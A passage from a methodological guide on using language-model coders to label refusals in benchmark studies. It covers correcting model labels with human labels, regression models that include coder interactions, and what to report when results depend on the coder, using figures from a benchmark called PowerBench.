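| 500 human labels alone | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points |
| Full correction | ±3.2 points | ±1.7 points |
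| Correction with the best weight | ±2.5 points | ±1.6 points |

With the less accurate coder, the full correction is no more precise than ignoring the model, but with the more accurate coder it cuts the margin of error by almost half.

Wide margins lead researchers to miss real effects. Suppose two studied models truly differ by five points, and researchers use the weighted correction with the less accurate coder. They would detect the difference about 80% of the time with 500 human labels per model, but only about a quarter of the time with 100.

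Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they combined model labels with some human ones without correction, they found a difference in 30% to 38% of the tests where none existed. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrections raised the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%.

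Baumann and colleagues suggest leaving the combined labels uncorrected when missing an effect would be worse than reporting a false one. That seems hard to recommend for published findings, since about a third of the true nulls would then be reported as effects. It could be reasonable in an early search for patterns that people will check later. For a main finding, accepting the wider interval or collecting more human labels is better.

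### Statistical models that include the coder

Instead of repeating every analysis by hand, researchers can put both coders' labels into one regression:

log-odds of "refusal" = baseline + studied model + condition + coder + (coder × condition) + response

The coder term measures overall strictness, which doesn't affect contrasts on this scale. The product of coder and condition, called an *interaction*, measures how much a contrast depends on the coder. A second interaction, between coder and studied model, does the same for comparisons between models. The response term accounts for both coders labeling the same text. Without it, the regression would treat two labels for one response as independent observations.

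In PowerBench's English data, the odds of refusal for the other four models are 1.54 times those for deepseek-v4-pro under the primary coder and 1.27 times under the second. The interaction is the ratio of these two figures, 1.21, and it would be 1 if the coders differed only in overall strictness.

The choice of scale can affect whether a difference looks smaller or larger under a second coder. Hindi's lead over English is smaller under the second coder than the first in percentage points (7.4 against 8.2), but larger as an odds ratio (1.77 against 1.68). Researchers should therefore test the interaction between coder and language on the same scale they use to report the finding.

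The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends a Bayesian form of these regressions in *LLM judges on trial*. The Bayesian form gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when labels are scarce. The accompanying paper, *Skewed Score* (2025), adds terms for a coder's preference for its own responses or for longer ones. Its examples all use simulated data, so they don't show how large these biases are in practice.

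Differences between coders can matter even when they account for little of the variation in scores. In the study of Bayesian models, they accounted for 0.9% of the variation, while differences between articles accounted for 32.0%. Yet the 4.6-point difference between Claude and GPT-5.1 was about half the size of the study's main contrast. It did not distort that contrast because every coder rated every quotation.

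With only two coders, the regression describes those two and can't estimate how much a third would differ. It also can't separate a bias that both share from a real effect. The only way to tell the two apart within the same analysis is to add human labels for some responses in every condition and treat people as a further coder.

### What to report

A study should publish both coders' rates and the number of responses for every condition in the shared sample. For each main contrast, it should also report the value under each coder, the difference between the two values, and a confidence interval for that difference from a clustered bootstrap.

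Reporting only that a result is significant under one coder and not under the other can be misleading. If the contrast is 3.0 points under one coder and 2.8 under the other, both with a margin of error of 2.9, only the first is significant, but the two coders practically agree.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises setting the required level of agreement according to how the study will use the labels. For a study of contrasts, that means deciding in advance how large a change in a contrast would alter the conclusion. A one-point change hardly matters to PowerBench's eight-point gap between Hindi and English, but it could remove most of a difference between two directions of a country swap.

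A paper's abstract or main results should name any conclusion that reverses, disappears or changes greatly in size when the coder changes, and give both values. In PowerBench, one example is the gap between deepseek-v4-pro and the other four models on English requests, which is 5.3 points under one coder and 2.4 under the other. The paper should separately list findings it could not test with the second coder, such as PowerBench's comparisons with the control requests.
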